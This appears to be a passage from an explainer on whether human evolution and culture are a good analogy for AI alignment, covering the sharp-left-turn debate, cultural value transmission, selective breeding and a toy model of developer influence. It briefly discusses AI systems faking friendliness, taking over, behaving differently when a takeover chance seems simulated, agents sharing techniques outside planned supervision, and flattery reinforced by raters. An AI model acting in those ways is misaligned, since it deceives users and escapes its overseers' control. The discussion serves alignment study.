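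Yudkowsky and Soares emphasise this difference between understanding and caring in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, a page of their book's online supplement. They ask readers to imagine someone shut in a box with trillions of conversations between aliens and an enormous amount of time to study them. That person could learn to predict what drunk aliens say without getting drunk. A model could similarly predict what people say about betraying a friend without being loyal to anyone.

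The thought experiment shows that prediction doesn't have to create a motive, but training on text might still create one. Experiments like *Alignment Pretraining* suggest that such training can affect a model's choices as well as its knowledge. Those choices were between written answers, so they are only modest evidence about motives.

Human history suggests another reason for caution. Culture had no concept of fitness, but it had a close substitute. Cannell quotes the biblical instruction to be fruitful and multiply, and mentions the old nobility's concern with bloodlines. In France the Catholic Church taught for centuries that marriage was for having children, yet birth rates in secular regions fell within decades. A value can be common in a culture and backed by powerful institutions and still lose its influence. The human values in a training corpus could also lose influence if other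 values spread better.

### When abilities jump

Soares's "sharp left turn" is the claim that alignment fails when abilities leap ahead. If culture gave humans both their new abilities and many of their new values, that would explain why the two arrived together. This makes the claim more convincing for humans, but for AI the claim then depends on whether AI systems will go through anything like the arrival of culture.

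Pope thinks they won't. In his account, the human jump happened because culture began to save learning that each generation had previously lost at death. AI developers don't delete a trained network and start again after every small adjustment to the training process. To repeat the human jump by the same mechanism, he argues, a developer would have to

- deliberately create an inner optimizer whose own training objective doesn't mention human values, just as the brain's reward circuitry and prediction errors don't mention fitness
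- give it billions of times more optimization power than the outer optimizer
- let it run without supervision, limits or intervention.

Pope compares this to a car company that uses landmines as hubcaps because insane space clowns run it. Its cars explode, but other manufacturers can learn nothing from that. Training an AI this way would also waste computing power. Researchers have tried nesting one training process inside another, in one case with the inner process using 10 to 40 times as much computation as the outer one. Later work achieved about the same performance with almost all of the inner computation removed.

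Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, thinks these conditions demand far too much. In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* (2023), he argues that an inner optimizer is no safer for having been created by accident, and that it only has to be better than the outer process at whatever matters, not a billion times better.

His answer on supervision is the most relevant to culture. He argues that reproduction supervises culture, because groups that have too few children shrink. Monastic movements limited their own size in this way. But this supervision worked better when culture changed slowly. Culture now changes quickly relative to a human lifetime, so reproduction still affects it but is too slow to control it, and many more people live in cultures with very low birth rates.

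The best reason to think that culture strengthens the analogy is that it gives an example of a trained system producing a second, faster search that the original process couldn't steer. Mowshowitz doesn't show that AI systems will produce such a search, but he shows that Pope's condition of no supervision is stricter than the human case requires.

Pope's list covers only jumps that happen for the same reasons as the human one, as he pointed out in his reply, and he doesn't claim that AI can go wrong in no other way. The two therefore disagree mostly about evidence. Let G be the hypothesis that general features of optimizers lead to sudden jumps in ability. How strongly the human jump supports G depends on the ratio

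P(jump | G) / P(jump | not G)

Pope replies that Soares's argument requires the lower probability to be close to 0. Pope puts it close to 1, because he thinks culture would have caused the jump anyway. Mowshowitz argues that if civilisation had taken millions of years of steady progress, and people had consciously pursued fitness, everyone would have changed their expectations about AI. He concludes that the actual history must be evidence too.

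He is right about the logic, but the evidence may still be very weak. Suppose someone initially gives G a 50 per cent probability, with P(jump | G) = 0.9999 and P(jump | not G) = 0.99. A history without a jump would lower the probability of G to 1 per cent, but the actual history raises it only to 50.2 per cent. If P(jump | not G) were 0.5 instead, the actual history would raise it to 67 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they show that the dispute depends on how well anyone can explain the human jump. Kulveit doubts that anyone understands it well enough to be as confident as Pope.

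Byrnes (2025), in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, uses human evolution to present the case that capabilities generalize further than alignment, but then argues that human evolution isn't a great analogy for advanced AI.

### The route that most resembles culture

Pope accepts that AI abilities could still rise very quickly if AI systems contribute to AI research or keep improving the data they learn from. He considers the data route riskier because it allows "strange feedback loops" that could take a system away from human-compatible values. He thinks most models get their values much more from their data than from their architecture or training settings, so changing the text might affect how nice a model is, while changing the training algorithm should hardly matter.

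He still thinks the risk is manageable, because training a model to act a certain way in one situation mainly makes it act similarly in similar situations, and current alignment methods already work on models that have read very varied text. He is less confident about the long-term effects of training new models on the output of older ones. This is an important concession from a critic of the analogy, since that kind of training is the part of AI development that most resembles cultural transmission.

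Mowshowitz sees a close resemblance in both routes, since people work out how to teach other people and make special materials for teaching their children. Pope agrees that refining data is the closer match, but expects a smaller jump than the human one because AI development hasn't been wasting learning on a comparable scale. A model also needs new experiments to get far in a new field, as human scientists do, and can't just rewrite what it already knows.

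The message board that OpenAI's agents used in July 2026 met only some of Pope's conditions. OpenAI hadn't intended the agents to communicate, so their store of shared techniques grew for several days without the supervision OpenAI had planned. But nobody had created this store deliberately, and it had far less than a billion times the optimization power of the agents' training. If similar episodes cause serious harm, they will support Mowshowitz's point that the conditions don't all have to hold.

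Some readers have asked whether long chains of reasoning now meet the conditions, since a model may take thousands of steps on a problem before it gets any reward. One reply is that developers can train a model on the contents of its reasoning, while natural selection can't write a person's experiences into the genome. The model also keeps what it knew about human values before it started reasoning, unlike a newborn, which has to learn everything again.

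### How large would the gap be?

If AI systems get their values largely from culture, the gap between those values and what developers want depends on what the culture contains, how it changes, and how well developers correct it. A model that copied typical human values would start out imperfect, but much closer to what its developers want than a career-minded couple are to maximising their reproductive fitness.

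But the text contains more than human values. People repeat a story because it is exciting, and share an argument because it flatters their side. Culture selects for what spreads, not for human welfare or genetic fitness, and what spreads is more likely to reach a training corpus whether or not it expresses a good value. For example, a novel about an AI that takes over the world would probably sell more copies than one about an AI that quietly does as it is told.

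Boyd and Richerson describe a trade-off in humans between gaining skills from others and picking up harmful ideas. The same trade-off applies to any general learner that relies on knowledge it can't check for itself. A model that learned only from claims its developers had verified would know very little.

Developers can ease this trade-off by filtering the text before training a model on it. Natural selection couldn't screen everything a child read or heard, and could only adjust the brain's general tendencies, such as whom to copy, over generations. But a filter still needs a person or another model to decide which values are bad, and it can't remove a value that nobody recognises.

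Culture also affects how the gap changes from one generation of models to the next. In the original argument, each new model can acquire unintended goals during its own training. With cultural transmission, it can also inherit them from text that earlier models wrote. A small gap in one generation is less reassuring because it may grow in the next. It may also shrink, as the owl preference did when models passed it on through lists of numbers.

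*The Selfish Machine*, a paper in the philosophy of science, describes an optimistic argument that AI systems won't develop drives for dominance because they aren't products of natural selection. The paper notes that others have called this false reassurance. The cultural explanation gives one reason to agree with them, which is that a model can pick up ambition from what people write about it. The same reason counts against Heylighen's reassurance.

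### Small genomes and huge networks

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that AI systems differ greatly from evolved species and advise care with biological analogies. But they think the differences make AI systems less likely to be kind. On the same page of their supplement, they argue that people became capable of real friendship partly because a genome holds so little information.

Looking like a good friend helped early humans survive. A genome couldn't hold complete instructions for faking friendship in every situation, so natural selection favoured a simpler design, a brain that actually cares about its friends. It favoured real honesty for a similar reason, because early humans had to appear honest before they were clever enough to know when they could safely lie.

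Gradient descent has much more room to store information than natural selection does. It adjusts every parameter in the network, and Yudkowsky and Soares say it can learn more from a thousand batches of text than natural selection encodes in a thousand generations. A network can therefore store a vast number of separate patterns for friendly conversation without having any general concern for other people. They also don't think training AI systems in simulated tribes would help. Evolution itself would probably not produce human values a second time if it started again from jellyfish, and most evolved animals don't have them. Male lions, for example, routinely kill other lions' cubs.

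This account explains friendship and honesty through genes and says little about teaching. But adults praise children for telling the truth and scold them for lying. If that is a large part of why people are honest, post-training could teach models some honesty in a similar way, and the small size of the genome matters less. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that praise only works on a brain that already cares about other people's approval, and that a model might just learn when honesty is rewarded. Knowing how much of human honesty is learned wouldn't settle this, because a model may respond differently to the same lessons.

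The greater capacity of gradient descent also has a consequence they don't discuss. A system that can store so many patterns will absorb more of the culture it reads, including moral arguments and bad examples.

### Selective breeding

Several critics prefer to compare AI training to selective breeding. Unlike natural selection, a breeder has a purpose, chooses the animals' surroundings and decides which ones reproduce. Developers similarly choose the training text and the behaviour they reward. One critical reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's book uses dogs as a fairly encouraging example. Over about ten thousand years with people, dogs have developed strong hormonal responses to human faces and lower levels of stress hormones than wolves. Most breeds that people haven't selected for aggression rarely attack unprovoked.

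According to the same reply, gradient descent should work better than breeding because it adjusts each parameter in a useful direction, while a breeder has to wait for useful variation to appear. A language model can also describe an ideal companion in detail, whereas no dog's genome contains that concept. Finally, developers can choose what to reward, while parents have to work with whatever a child's brain finds rewarding, which sometimes includes cruelty.

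The example of dogs is only partly reassuring, because an extremely intelligent dog might prefer a world full of perfect owners and replace actual humans to get it. A defender of the original analogy objected that breeders never see how their dogs would behave with vastly more power. Humans went from having few options to having many, and a powerful AI system might do the same. Developers can't easily test how a system would respond to that change, because it might not treat a simulated chance to take over as real.

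The breeding comparison also leaves out culture. A puppy learns something from other dogs, but it doesn't learn from the writing of millions of strangers. A closer comparison would be a breeder who selects for gentleness and then lets every litter grow up in a feral pack. The breeder would still have a good deal of influence, but the dogs' temperament would also depend on the pack.

### Developers in place of parents

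The spread condition from the human case can illustrate how these influences might combine, but nobody has fitted it to real AI systems. For children, v was the share of learning that came from their parents. For a language model, let v be the share of influence on its values that developers control, through the documents they write or select and through post-training. The rest comes from text developers use as they find it, some of it written by earlier models.

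Consider a value that the developers don't want. Let s be the fraction by which they reduce it within their share of influence, and b the extra influence that it has elsewhere because people and models repeat it more often than the alternatives. While the value is rare, it becomes more common in each generation of models if

(1 − v)b > vs

The table compares two groups of developers. The first removes 90 per cent of the value within its share. The second would do the same but recognises only a quarter of the cases, which lowers s from 0.9 to 0.225.

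| Share of influence that developers control (v) | Extra influence needed if s = 0.9 | Extra influence needed if s = 0.225 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | More than 3.6 | More than 0.9 |
| 0.5 | More than 0.9 | More than 0.23 |
| 0.2 | More than 0.23 | More than 0.06 |

Developers who control half of the influence but recognise only a quarter of the cases are no better off than developers who control a fifth of it and recognise every case. Better detection may therefore help as much as more control over the text when values are hard to recognise.

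Developers are in a much better position than parents or natural selection. A parent can't do much about what a child's schoolteacher admires, short of joining a closed community like the Amish. Natural selection could act on harmful values only through births and deaths. A developer can raise v by replacing web text with selected documents and raise s by checking more carefully, both before training the next model.

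However, v depends on more than the share of the text that developers choose. In *Alignment Pretraining*, extra documents that made up about 1 per cent of the training text greatly changed the models' answers, so a small amount of well-chosen text can have a large influence. Post-training comes last and may have more influence than its size suggests. The condition also assumes that influences add up in a simple way, which they may not. Each company controls only its own share, which excludes text from its competitors' models, so a careful developer can still inherit a careless developer's mistakes.

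The condition also covers cases that culture can't explain. Suppose the unwanted value is a tendency to flatter users, and the people who rate answers slightly prefer flattery. The developers' own methods then strengthen the tendency, so s is negative. With s = −0.1, the value spreads even if b is 0, and it spreads fastest when v is 1, meaning the developers control everything. This is the problem in the original evolution argument, that training can favour something other than what its designers wanted.
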